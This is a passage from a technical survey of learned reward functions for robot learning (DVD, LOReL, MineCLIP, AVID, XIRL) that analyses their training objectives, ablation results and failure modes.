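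Like the action classifier, DVD also has trouble with unfinished tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failures in its training data. A typical negative example shows a different action, so the network can reject it without detecting whether anything was completed. The light poke at the cup is the closest example to a failed push, but it counts as a separate task in the data.

DVD also extracts less information from a human video than a person would. A person would see which object to move, how far and how fast, but DVD's training discourages the network from using these details. It counts a video of a jar opening and a video of a drawer opening as a match, so the network learns to ignore the object. The planner therefore receives something closer to an action label than a demonstration.

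Chane-Sane and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated kitchen with several things to open. They used their own similarity measure but trained it on the same human clips, grouped by the same labels. When shown a person opening an ordinary door, the robot opened the correct door 69.4% of the time from the better of two camera positions. For a sliding door, the rate was 41.7%, although the same policy succeeded 99.2% of the time when the researchers picked the right recording for it. The robot did worse with the microwave, which it opened in 6.6% of attempts from the other camera position, slightly less often than when it chose recordings at random. It often opened something else, whereas a written instruction could have named the microwave.

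## Rewards from descriptions written by crowd workers (LOReL)

A reward function that uses written instructions needs examples to learn how words relate to changes in the robot's camera image. Nair and colleagues paid people to watch recordings of a robot and write down what it had done. Their method, Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning (LOReL), trains a success classifier on these recordings and descriptions.

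Written descriptions make recordings of failed attempts and random motion useful. If a robot tries to pick up a marker and misses, "reach to the marker" is still a true description of the video, so the video is a correct example of a different task. Nair and colleagues included this case in their guidelines for annotators, whom they asked to name only what the robot had successfully completed and to phrase it as a command. A score for the same video would be useful only for the task the robot was attempting. A robot that moves at random isn't attempting any task that could be scored, but it sometimes knocks a drawer shut, and an annotator can describe that.

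### Training on two images and a sentence

For an instruction l, the classifier computes R(s₀, s, l), the probability that the change from the first image s₀ to the current image s completes l. A convolutional network turns the two images into 128 numbers, and DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, turns the instruction into 768. A small network computes the probability from these numbers. Nair and colleagues freeze DistilBERT's weights because a few thousand descriptions are very little data for learning both what words mean and how they correspond to images.

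Because the score is relative to the first image, a robot can repeat "move right" from each new position and keep moving.

Training minimises the same kind of cross-entropy loss as DVD. Positive examples pair an instruction with a change that completes it, and negative examples pair it with a change that doesn't.

Each recording's first and last frames, paired with its description, form one obvious positive example. Frames near either end usually work too, so if the frames run from 0 to T, the first image can be any frame up to αT and the later image any frame from (1 − α)T onwards. On the real robot, α is 0.25. An episode of 50 frames has T = 49, so the first image can be any of frames 0 to 12 and the later one any of frames 37 to 49, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 positives instead of one. Some of these are wrong. For example, if the drawer was already open by frame 10, frames 12 and 40 show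 no movement of the drawer but are still labelled as opening it. In simulation, where recordings are plentiful, α is 0, so only the first and last frames are used.

Nair and colleagues create negative examples by pairing an instruction with images from a recording that has a different description. They also create them by swapping the two images in a correct example. If the original pair shows the left drawer opening, the swapped pair shows it closing, which shouldn't count as "open the left drawer". Both orders contain the same objects, so the network can't tell them apart just by recognising what is on the desk.

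The robot then uses the score for visual model predictive control. On the real robot, the planner compares 48 sequences of five actions in each of three rounds, carries out the best one, and plans again until the 30-step attempt ends. The first image stays the same throughout, so the reward always measures the change since the start.

### Different words for the same task

The rule for negatives treats any difference in wording as a difference in task. The two most common descriptions in the real-robot data were "open the left drawer" (140 uses) and "open left drawer" (101 uses). A recording of the left drawer opening can therefore be a positive example for one description and a false negative for the other, meaning a success labeled as a failure.

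The damage depends on how often mismatched negatives are false. Suppose the dataset has 3,200 descriptions, two for each of the 1,600 episodes that Nair and colleagues kept for training. Of the 3,060 that differ from "open the left drawer", 101 are the same instruction without "the", so about one mismatched negative in thirty is false. If training uses equal numbers of positives and mismatched negatives, a perfectly fitted classifier would give the opening drawer a score of 1/(1 + 0.033), or about 0.97, instead of 1. Other changes would still score near 0, and the planner would make the same choices. The problem becomes serious only when one task dominates the data and is described in many different ways. If half of the mismatched recordings showed the left drawer opening, the score would drop to 0.67.

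The simulated data contain a different version of this error. Their labels join everything that happened in an episode with "and", as in "close drawer and move black mug left". The drawer did close in that episode, but the rule can still use the episode as a negative example for "close drawer".

Several later reward models also get negatives from mismatched instructions and reversed videos, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) added a check for false negatives. A vision-language model describes a successful robot video, and a language model writes other commands that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot partly fulfils "place pepper in the shelf" but doesn't fulfil "clean the pot on the stove". Finally,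 a vision-language model rejects examples whose labels don't fit the video, which should catch a command that only rewords the original.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, a model trained without generated negatives had an average error of 1.45 points on a five-point scale. Adding the rewritten commands cut the error to 1.08. Many of the test examples were human-verified outputs of the same generation process, so the gain on ordinary robot failures could be smaller.

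### Simulation with labels from a program

The simulated experiments test how well the classifier learns from language, but not from crowd workers' language, because a program wrote the descriptions. Nair and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of an arm moving randomly at a table with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The program described each episode by comparing the true object positions before and after it, producing 2,311 distinct instructions in total. The descriptions contained no human mistakes, and they relied on information that a physical robot doesn't have.

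With the original commands, LOReL's robot succeeded 56% of the time on six tasks, such as closing the drawer and turning the tap left. LOReL beat the next best method, an imitation policy trained on the same recordings and labels, by more than 25%. Imitation is a poor fit for this data because it copies random actions.

The success criteria are lenient. An episode counts as a success if the robot moves the drawer or a mug 2 cm in the right direction, or turns the tap 18 degrees, even if it undoes the change before the episode ends. The 56% success rate therefore mostly shows that the robot connected each instruction with the right object and direction, not that it could finish closing a drawer.

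Nair and colleagues also tested instructions that were not in the classifier's training data. Changing the verb or the noun reduced success to 51%, and changing both reduced it to 47%. Nine volunteers supplied freer versions, such as "Spin nozzle left" for turning the tap, and success with these was 46%. When the researchers trained the language part from scratch instead of using a pretrained language model, success was 40% on the original commands and 21% on the volunteers' versions. A reward trained entirely on a program's stilted labels can therefore work with ordinary English, as long as the sentence refers to a task covered in training.

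### Five tasks on a real desk

For the real robot, Nair and colleagues reused 3,000 episodes from another project, in which a robot practised on an IKEA desk using reinforcement learning. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote two descriptions of each episode. The 6,000 descriptions included 1,699 distinct instructions, such as "Rub drawer handle" and "Hit the rack with the marker".

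The robot attempted each of five tasks ten times. The table gives percentage success rates for the full method and for versions that each omit one part of the training procedure.

| Task | Full method | No swapped images | No filtering | Only first and last frames as positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Open the right drawer | 40 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Move the stapler | 50 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
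| Reach the marker | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the cabinet | 80 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 66 | 36 | 26 | 32 |

An average of 66% is a good result for a reward learned from other people's leftover recordings, but the tasks are easy. The drawers started slightly open, and pulling one out by another inch counted as success. Any movement of the stapler also counted, and none of the tasks required the robot to grasp anything. When the researchers changed the first instruction to "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully", the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. This shows that the method tolerates longer sentences to some extent, but not whether the word "fully" affected the reward, since opening the drawer by another inch was enough to succeed.

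The whole gain from swapped images came from the three tasks that required moving an object. Success on these tasks was 18 out of 30 with swapped images and 3 out of 30 without, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On the two reaching tasks, success was 15 out of 20 either way.

Nair and colleagues suggest that swapped images stop the classifier from overfitting to the objects in a scene. This is plausible because the real dataset was small and its scenes varied, so a network could learn that certain objects tend to appear with certain instructions. The reaching tasks may not have had this problem because the arm fills much of the image, and its final position already distinguishes them from other tasks.

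In simulation, the swapped images made little difference. Removing them changed the success rate from 56% to 55%, while removing the mismatched negatives cut it to 27%. Nair and colleagues attribute this to the fixed scene and the much larger dataset. Another likely reason is that random movement both opens and closes the drawer, so the mismatched negatives for "open drawer" already include many examples of the drawer closing. On the real desk, the 25 most common descriptions include opening the left drawer, the right drawer and the cabinet, but they mention closing only in "open and close". The robot seldom closed anything, so the crowd's descriptions gave the classifier few examples of closing, and swapping the images supplied more.

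The swapped labels aren't always right. A stapler has moved whether it goes from left to right or from right to left, yet the method marks one of the two as a failure. Even so, the stapler task went from 0 to 5 successes in ten when the researchers included these labels. Making the network compare the two images must have helped more than the wrong labels hurt, at least on this dataset.

The claim that descriptions work on clumsy behaviour also depends on filtering. Nair and colleagues removed every episode in which the workers wrote that the robot had done nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. This left 1,600 of the 3,000 episodes. Without the filtering, the success rate fell to 26%. In simulation, the method still worked when nothing happened in about 20% of the episodes. LOReL can evidently use failed attempts, but many of its recordings must still show something that a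 person can recognise and name. The number of examples of each task may also matter. The workers used the two most common wordings for opening the left drawer 241 times and the matching wordings for the right drawer 95 times, and the robot did much better on the left drawer.

### What two images leave out

A classifier given only the first and last images ignores speed, and it also can't distinguish the arm moving in a full circle from the arm staying still. The training data had the same problem, since it included 53 descriptions of the robot opening and closing a drawer. If the drawer started closed, the two images might differ only in the position of the arm. Nair and colleagues suggest training on full video clips.

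*Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a household version, in which a robot must put a cup in the sink, turn the water on, turn it off and pick the cup up again. An attempt that skips the water could end in the same final image as a successful one. The method has a vision-language model describe the changes from frame to frame, given the robot's actions, and then rate the description from 0 to 3 against the instruction. Like LOReL, it describes behaviour before judging it, but the descriptions come from a model rather than crowd workers.

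In the post for SAIL, Nair reports that LOReL tolerated some rephrasing but "did not yet generalize well" to tasks outside the training set. A language model can help LOReL treat "shut" as "close", but it cannot provide what an unfamiliar task looks like from the robot's camera.

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, trained LOReL's approach on more varied data and tested it on new tasks. They used videos of successful and failed attempts at 40 simulated tasks to train the reward, then used the reward to train policies for six others. The policies also received a true signal when they finished the task. With that signal alone they succeeded 41% of the time, and adding LOReL's reward raised the rate to 59%. LOReL's reward therefore carries some information about unfamiliar tasks when the training data cover enough other tasks.

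Video-Language Critic, a reward model that scores the video so far instead of two images, reached 72% in the same test, though the margins of error overlap. It picked the one correct attempt out of six 80% of the time, compared with 36% for LOReL and about 17% for guessing. The extra frames may not be the main reason, because the model also started from CLIP's pretrained image and text encoders and was trained with a method that encouraged scores to rise during a successful video. RoboCLIP, another reward model that scores whole videos, did worse than LOReL at training policies, with a success rate of about 50%.

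More frames don't help when the cameras miss the relevant event. The Mechanical Turk workers watched from three viewpoints but couldn't feel whether a plug had clicked into its socket. Zhang and colleagues list hidden objects, too few viewpoints and missing history among the reasons why progress can be impossible to judge, and they argue that a model should be able to recognise such cases. LOReL's form let annotators report that they couldn't tell what the robot was doing. Filtering out those episodes made the other labels more reliable, but it also removed the only examples from which a classifier could have learned to withhold a score.

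### Text that comes with videos

Paying for descriptions limits the size of the dataset, but many online videos already come with speech that can be used instead. In *MineDojo* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues used such speech to reward agents in the video game Minecraft. They collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos and trained a network, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short clips paired with the words spoken at about the same time. The training raises the similarity between a clip and its own transcript and lowers the clip's similarity to other transcripts.

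To reward an agent, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the task and with several other prompts. If P is the probability that the frames match the task and N is the number of prompts, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Suppose the task is "shear a sheep" and there are three other prompts, such as "milk a cow", so N = 4. A match of P = 0.60 then gives a reward of 0.35, and a match at or below the guessing level of 0.25 gives no reward. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, without subtracting the guessing level, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero.

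The MineCLIP paper describes its rewards as competitive with handwritten ones. On the eight tasks that allowed a comparison, agents averaged about 37% success with MineCLIP and 45% with the handwritten rewards. A statistical test found no significant difference, but with only eight tasks and large variation between training runs, it could easily have missed one. The agents also received the game's own success signal. That signal alone almost never led to success on the four animal tasks, so MineCLIP clearly helped there.

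Its weakness comes from what people talk about in videos. A Mechanical Turk worker describing a robot had to decide whether it had completed something, but a Minecraft player may mention a chicken while planning to hunt it, chasing it or walking past it. The transcript is therefore a better guide to which things are on screen than to whether a task is complete. Fan and colleagues noticed that an agent looking for a static object, such as a portal, could learn to stare at it without going closer. For those tasks, they rewarded the increase in P from one step to the next.

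Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that many transcripts didn't match their clips at all. They used the published MineCLIP to train an agent to hunt a chicken, but it never succeeded. It kept looking at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward. Hunting cows with the published model succeeded only 11.6% of the time in their training set-up, compared with the 83.5% that Fan and colleagues had reported, so the result depends heavily on how the agent learns from the reward.

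Jiang and colleagues then retrained the network on cleaner pairs of clips and text. Average success at hunting cows, sheep, pigs and chickens rose from about 10% to 20%, though results varied widely between runs. The transcripts alone had not taught the network to reward an agent for approaching its target, so they also made the network less confident in a match if the animal looked small on screen. They used apparent size as a stand-in for progress because an animal looks bigger as the agent gets closer. With this change, average success rose to about 36%.

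## Rewards from human video translated into robot images (AVID)

LOReL avoids the domain gap by training on video of the robot itself. AVID (automated visual instruction-following with demonstrations) translates video of a person into images of the robot. Smith and colleagues film someone making coffee, translate the frames into images of a robot arm doing the same, and train success classifiers on those images. If the translation is good, the classifiers don't have to learn that a hand and a gripper are equivalent, because they are trained only on images of grippers. The translation makes mistakes, so a person checks the robot's apparent successes while it practises, and the answers are used to correct the classifiers.

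### Translating without matched pairs

AVID trains its translator with CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN needs only a collection of human images, X, and a separate collection of robot images, Y, so nobody has to stage matched pairs, such as a hand holding a cup and a gripper holding the same cup in the same place.

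It consists of four networks. One translator, G, turns human images into robot images, and another, F, turns robot images into human ones. A discriminator, D_Y, estimates the probability that a robot image came from the camera and not from G, and D_X does the same job for human images. The adversarial loss for G and D_Y is

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E[log D_Y(y) + log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

where x is a human image, y is a robot image and E is the average over the training images. Training adjusts D_Y to raise this value and G to lower it. If D_Y gives real images 0.9 and translated ones 0.1, the value is about −0.21. If G improves until D_Y can only guess, giving 0.5 to both, the value falls to −1.39. F and D_X have the same loss with the two domains exchanged.

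This loss only makes G(x) look like some robot image. G could turn every picture of a hand lifting a cup into a convincing picture of an idle arm. The cycle loss therefore penalises translations that the other translator can't undo:

L_cyc(G, F) = E[‖x − F(G(x))‖₁ + ‖y − G(F(y))‖₁]

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full objective adds the two adversarial losses to λ times the cycle loss, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. AVID translates each frame separately.

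For the coffee task, Smith and colleagues trained CycleGAN without anyone having to demonstrate the task on the robot. They used 900 images from 30 human demonstrations, 500 images of a person moving about without doing the task, and about 8,000 images of the robot moving at random. Random motion would almost never produce an image of the robot holding a cup, so a person rearranged the scene six times, sometimes by putting the cup in the gripper.

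### A good cycle with the wrong meaning

CycleGAN assumes a one-to-one mapping between the two sets of images. Smith and colleagues make this more plausible by using human and robot images with similar shapes and viewpoints, but it can't be exactly true. Many positions of a person's fingers around a cup correspond to the same position of a two-fingered gripper, so the robot image doesn't visibly show which hand position F should restore. *Extremely Weak Supervised Image-to-Image Translation for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) points out that a translator can hide the missing information in the translated image, so accurately reconstructing the original doesn't prove that the translation preserved its visible content.

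Even when a correct one-to-one mapping exists, CycleGAN may learn a different one. Suppose half the images in each collection show the cup on the table and half show it in the coffee machine. G could swap the two, drawing the robot's cup on the table whenever the person's cup is in the machine, and F could swap them back. The translations would look realistic and occur in the right proportions, so the discriminators could not tell them from real images, and the cycle loss would be zero. A classifier trained on these translations would reward the robot for leaving the cup on the table. *Sem-GAN* (2018) notes that any one-to-one mapping between groups of images satisfies the cycle constraint. Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of error when they used CycleGAN to convert street photographs into label maps, and it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings.

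Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem formally in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. Let g* be the correct translation, and let m be an invertible map that rearranges the human images without changing their overall distribution. For a bell curve centred on μ, one such map is m(x) = 2μ − x. Applying m and then g* produces robot images with the right distribution, and the combined map is invertible, so neither of CycleGAN's losses can rule it out. Such maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

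The same paper proves that a single matched pair can be enough to identify g* if the true translation is invertible and each part of the input affects only a limited part of the output, in a suitable pattern. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, it recommends up to about ten pairs. Posing a robot to match ten frames of a human video would take little work, so adding such pairs to AVID looks sensible, although a hand and a gripper don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

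CycleGAN tends to change images as little as possible. Zhu and colleagues found that it often succeeded at changing colour and texture but had little success with shape. When trained to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered them. This tendency probably prevents most swaps in AVID, since leaving the cup where it is requires less change than moving it. But it also makes turning a hand into a gripper harder. AVID's published translations include a gripper in the wrong place and a deformed cup.

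### From chosen frames to a reward

AVID uses only a few frames from each translated video, taken where a person has marked the end of a stage of the task. Coffee making has three stages: picking up the cup, placing it in the machine and pressing the button. The other task, retrieving a cup from a closed drawer, has five: grasping the handle, opening the drawer, lifting the arm, picking up the cup and placing it on top. Smith and colleagues added the lifting stage because the robot otherwise bumped into the open drawer. To add it, they only had to mark one more moment in each video.

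Each stage i has its own success classifier, C_i. The positive examples are the translated frames that end the stage, and the negatives are other robot images. The planner's reward is log C_i, so raising the predicted probability of success from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. This gives the robot some guidance far from the goal, as long as the classifier's very small probabilities rise as the robot gets closer.

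Using only the ends of stages limits the damage from bad translations, because 90 images have to be right for coffee making instead of 900. However, the positives are translated images while many of the negatives come straight from the camera, so a classifier could learn to detect translation flaws instead of the position of the cup. A real success would then get a low score. Smith and colleagues give these flaws as one reason to keep training the classifiers on images from the robot's practice.

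### Practising with a person at the keyboard

The robot learns one stage at a time, as follows.

1. It plans movements that raise the score of the current stage's classifier and carries out an attempt.
2. If the classifier gives the final image a probability of 0.8 or less, the robot switches to the previous stage's classifier as its reward, which leads it back to where the stage began. It then tries again. After three unsuccessful attempts, the classifiers and the prediction model train on the new images.
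3. If the probability exceeds 0.8, the robot stops and a person presses a key to mark the attempt as a success or a failure.
4. After a "yes", the final image joins the positives and the robot starts the next stage.
5. After a "no", the image joins the negatives. The robot moves at random from the same position and requests several more labels, which supply examples close to the classifier's mistake. The classifiers then train again.

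After the last stage, the robot works through the stages in reverse to restore the scene. The person has to step in only for problems such as a fallen cup.

The idea of checking only apparent successes comes from *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Only a high-scoring image can be a false positive, so low-scoring ones don't need checking. Singh and colleagues found that labelling the highest-scoring images worked better than labelling the ones the classifier was least certain about. The rule has a drawback in AVID, because the person is never asked about a real success that scores 0.7, and the robot undoes it and tries again.

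Singh and colleagues also tested how much the labels help. A real robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, with ten trials per task. With a classifier that stayed fixed during practice, it failed every trial. With 25 to 75 human labels per task, it succeeded in 60% of trials with the mug, 100% with the cloth and 0% with the book. A version that used no labels during practice and treated the robot's own images as negatives succeeded in 0%, 100% and 60% of trials, in the same order. With both the labels and these negatives, the robot succeeded in every trial. AVID also combines human answers with a steady supply of practice images, so these results are good evidence for its design. They are especially useful because Smith and colleagues didn't test AVID without the key presses.

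Human labels can also keep a classifier useful when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while a robot learned to push a piece of candy. A fixed classifier's agreement with the human labels fell to about 46%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that kept training on the labels agreed with them less after each change but recovered, ending at about 96%. These figures come from a single run, and the measure counts any unconfirmed success as a failure, so they reflect agreement with the operator more than accuracy.

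Classifiers with a fixed threshold are still in use. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module, and gives a reward of 1 when its predicted probability exceeds 0.85.

### Coffee making and cup retrieval

Smith and colleagues compared AVID with five alternatives on a Sawyer robot arm, with ten trials per task. Two of the alternatives learned from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. One was behavioural cloning, the basic form of imitation learning, and the other had to infer the actions from the robot video. The table gives success rates in per cent.

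| Method | Source of demonstrations | Coffee, first stage | Coffee, whole task | Cup, first stage | Cup, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Human video | 100 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Imitating whole translated videos | Human video | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AVID's stages, but planning in pixels | Human video | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Time-contrastive network (rewards similarity to the human video) | Human video | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
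| Imitation with inferred actions | Teleoperation | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | Teleoperation | 90 | 90 | 100 | 40 |

AVID was the only method to complete either task from human video, and the difference between seven or eight successes and none is too large to put down to luck. The comparison with behavioural cloning is less certain, because AVID's lead of 7 to 4 on cup retrieval and its deficit of one on coffee making could both easily be chance. AVID also had advantages over cloning, including about an hour of supervised practice and the ability to retry a failed stage during the final test. No person helped in that test, so the robot relied on the trained classifiers to determine when to retry.

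The ablations give stronger evidence that the full method works than they do about why it works. Imitating whole translated videos failed on both tasks, but so did imitating real robot video with inferred actions, so bad translation can't be the only reason. The version that planned in pixels kept AVID's translated images, stages and human feedback, but its prediction model was too slow to train during practice or to replan after each action. No version of AVID used real robot images of the completed stages, so the ablations don't directly measure how much translation hurt performance.

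The coffee result also depends on a lenient rule that counts hovering within 5 cm above the button as a press. The table of results by stage shows the same 80% success after placing the cup and at the end, so the robot reached the button every time it had placed the cup. The experiment didn't test whether the robot could learn to press the button from these images.

AVID required modest human work. Filming took about 20 minutes per task, and practice required 131 key presses for coffee making (about one for every 23 images collected) and 126 for cup retrieval. Someone also had to mark the ends of the stages, rearrange the scene for the random recordings and fix occasional accidents. The coffee task used about 180 minutes of robot time in total.

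Most of this work has to be repeated for each new task, whereas DVD, once trained, needs only one new video. Smith and colleagues point out that tasks can share some of the work. For example, the translator for cup retrieval would also work for putting the cup back. They also made a first attempt at training one translator for both of their tasks.

### AVID's reward without the human check

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021) rebuilt AVID's reward to compare it with their own method in *Learning by Watching*. They used simulated robots and replaced AVID's planner with a reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a classifier on 15 translated human videos per task before practice began, and they don't describe dividing tasks into stages or asking a person questions. They trained a second classifier on actual images of the simulated robot instead of translated ones. The table gives success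 rates in per cent over ten episodes.

| Reward | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Closing a drawer | Coffee making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 35 robot videos | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| AVID's reward, 15 translated human videos | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Learning by Watching, 1 human video | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

These numbers are weak evidence about AVID as a whole, because the re-implementation lacks the human corrections that were supposed to make up for bad translations. The coffee task was also different. In the re-implementation, the robot only had to move a cup under the outlet, which it did 40% of the time, while the original AVID placed its cup in the machine 80% of the time on a real robot.

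The first two rows are more informative because both classifiers used the same control algorithm. Averaged over the five tasks, success was 70% with robot images and 50% with translated human images. Some of this gap may come from the difference in the number of videos, but the translations also had obvious faults. In the pushing task, CycleGAN sometimes drew the robot in poses that didn't match the person's. It also sometimes erased the red cube, and a classifier can't learn where the cube belongs from images that don't show it.

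Translation explains only part of the failure at sliding, where the robot had to push a puck so that it stopped on a target beyond the arm's reach. Even the classifier trained on robot images reached only 30%. A picture of the puck resting on the target gives the robot little information about how hard to push.

Xiong and colleagues also translate the human video, using a different translator, but then reduce each frame to keypoints, a few image positions that track the arm and the object. At each step, the reward is higher the closer the robot's keypoints are to those in the most similar frame of the translated video. A second term compares how the keypoints change from one step to the next. Xiong and colleagues say the keypoints reduce the effect of translation errors. The reward also covers the whole movement instead of only its end, which could explain much of the improvement at sliding.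 Their method learned from one video with the object and target in fixed positions, and like AVID, it needs the person's arm to be posed much like the robot's.

### Hiding the hand or replacing it

Translation may be unnecessary if the hand can be kept out of the image. Kim, Wu and Finn (2023), in *Giving Robots a Hand*, attached cameras to a person's forearm and to a robot's arm, then blacked out the top 36% of every image, where the hand or gripper appeared. They trained policies on the masked videos and compared them with policies trained on human videos translated by CycleGAN. In environments missing from the robot demonstrations, success averaged 63.6% with masking and 37.9% with translation. On longer tasks that appeared only in the human videos, the averages were 58.75% and 12.5%.

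This is strong evidence against CycleGAN for that camera position, though the experiment trained policies rather than rewards. With a fixed camera like AVID's, the hand moves around the image and often covers the object, so a mask would have to follow the hand and might hide the object too. *UniLatent* (2026), which transfers policies between robots, reports that a method based on removing the robot's pixels was brittle in frames with a lot of interaction. A newer image generator often drew plausible robots, but with distorted links or gaps between parts when the pose was difficult or something blocked the view.

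According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, several recent methods track the person's hand, erase the arm and draw a computer-generated robot in its place. *H2R-Grounder* (2025) instead generates the robot video from markers of the person's pose, also without matched pairs. Because the tracked pose determines where the robot goes, these methods are much less able than CycleGAN to swap one situation for another.

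Most of this work produces training data for policies, but its remaining errors would also matter for a reward. Wang and colleagues warn that erasing the arm can alter the object or the place where the hand touches it. Those parts of the image often show whether a grasp has succeeded. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) tries to prevent such errors by reconstructing the contact points in 3D and fitting the robot's grasp to them.

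## Rewards from the order of frames, without labels (XIRL)

The only supervision in XIRL, by Zakka and colleagues, is a collection of videos in which agents with different bodies complete the same task. Unlike AVID, it doesn't need a person to mark where each stage of the task ends or to check the robot's apparent successes.

The idea is that such videos already contain a measure of progress. Suppose a hand, a pair of tongs and a gripper each move some pens into a cup. The videos differ in speed, appearance and how many pens move at a time, but they all start with the pens on the table and end with the pens in the cup. To match a moment in one video to the corresponding moment in another, a network has to rely on what the videos share, mainly the state of the pens. Its embeddings should then change as the task advances and stay much the same when only the hand or tool changes.

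### Atari agents that followed YouTube videos

Unlabelled video had already worked as a source of reward outside robotics. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) trained agents on three Atari games where points are very rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs about 100 steps to reach the first points, so an agent playing at random almost never scores.

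For each game, the team trained a network on three YouTube videos of people playing. The network learned to estimate how many frames separated two images from the same video. It also learned to match images with the game's sounds, which often accompany events such as picking up a key. The team then used the network to compute embeddings for another video and placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever the embedding of its screen came close enough to one of the next two checkpoints. The table gives average scores.

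| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Earlier agent, trained on demonstrations with recorded actions | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Agent with the video reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Agent with the video reward and the game's points | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

With the game's points alone, the same learning algorithm never scored in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, so the video reward clearly made the difference. But the setting was favourable, because the YouTube players controlled the same character in the same rooms as the agent, which could therefore retrace their route. The researchers also chose videos of skilled players, so the videos were unlabelled only in a narrow sense. In all four Private Eye videos, for example, the player scored more than 100,000 points.

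Checkpoints from a single video work less well for a robot. A gripper that carries pens one at a time never passes through the checkpoints of a hand that scoops up all five. XIRL therefore doesn't use a reference video, but it builds on a test that Aytar and colleagues used to choose between embeddings. They took a frame from one video, found the nearest frame in a second video, and then found the frame in the first video nearest to that one. The original frame passed if this final frame was at most one frame away from it. With their best embedding, 44.2% of frames passed, compared with 30.5% with raw pixels.

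### A round trip between two videos

The test can compare finished networks but can't train one, because it picks a single nearest frame. A small change in the network usually leaves that choice the same, so the result doesn't show which changes would help. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) solved this by replacing the nearest frame with a weighted average of all frames.

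Let u₀, u₁, … be the embeddings of the first video's frames and v₀, v₁, … those of the second. Starting from frame t of the first video, each frame j of the second gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from u_t:

α_j = exp(−‖u_t − v_j‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖u_t − v_k‖²)

The soft nearest neighbour is the average ṽ = Σ_j α_j v_j. The return trip uses the same formula to weight the frames of the first video by their distance from ṽ:

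β_k = exp(−‖ṽ − u_k‖²) / Σ_i exp(−‖ṽ − u_i‖²)

The trip returns to the average frame number under these weights, μ = Σ_k β_k k. The loss is the squared error (μ − t)².

Suppose each video has three frames and each embedding is a single number. The first video has embeddings (0, 1, 2), the second has (0.1, 0.9, 2.1), and the trip starts from the first video's middle frame (t = 1). The squared distances to the second video's frames are 0.81, 0.01 and 1.21, which give weights of about 0.26, 0.57 and 0.17 and a soft neighbour of about 0.90. The weights on the way back round to the same values, so the trip returns to frame 0.92 and the loss is about 0.007.

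The first frame has a much higher loss, although its counterpart is just as close. Its soft neighbour is 0.36, and the trip returns to frame 0.50, giving a loss of 0.25. The embeddings are so close together that the wrong frames get a lot of weight. Multiplying all six embeddings by 3 cuts this loss to less than a millionth. Training therefore pushes the embeddings of different moments apart as well as bringing those of corresponding moments together. It also rules out giving every image the same embedding, because every trip would then return to the middle of the video.

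The loss depends little on the direction of time. If the second video ran backwards, with embeddings (2.1, 0.9, 0.1), all the losses would stay the same, because the soft neighbour doesn't depend on the order of the frames it averages. An encoder could in principle match the start of one video with the end of another, much as AVID's image cycle consistency allows swapped translations. This probably doesn't happen because a single encoder processes all the videos, and scenes at the start of a task tend to look more like each other than like scenes at the end.

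Dwibedi and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the matched frames of two videos come in the same order. Tau is 1 if they always do and −1 if they always come in the opposite order. For videos of people pouring drinks, the squared error gave a tau of 0.61. A second version of the loss, which also penalises return trips whose weights are spread over many frames, raised it to 0.85. Zakka and colleagues describe XIRL with the plain squared error, so the second version might give it better embeddings.

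### Distance to the goal as the reward

After training the encoder φ, XIRL freezes it and averages the embeddings of the final frames of all the videos. This average, g, represents the completed task. The reward for an image s is

r(s) = −(1/κ) ‖φ(s) − g‖²

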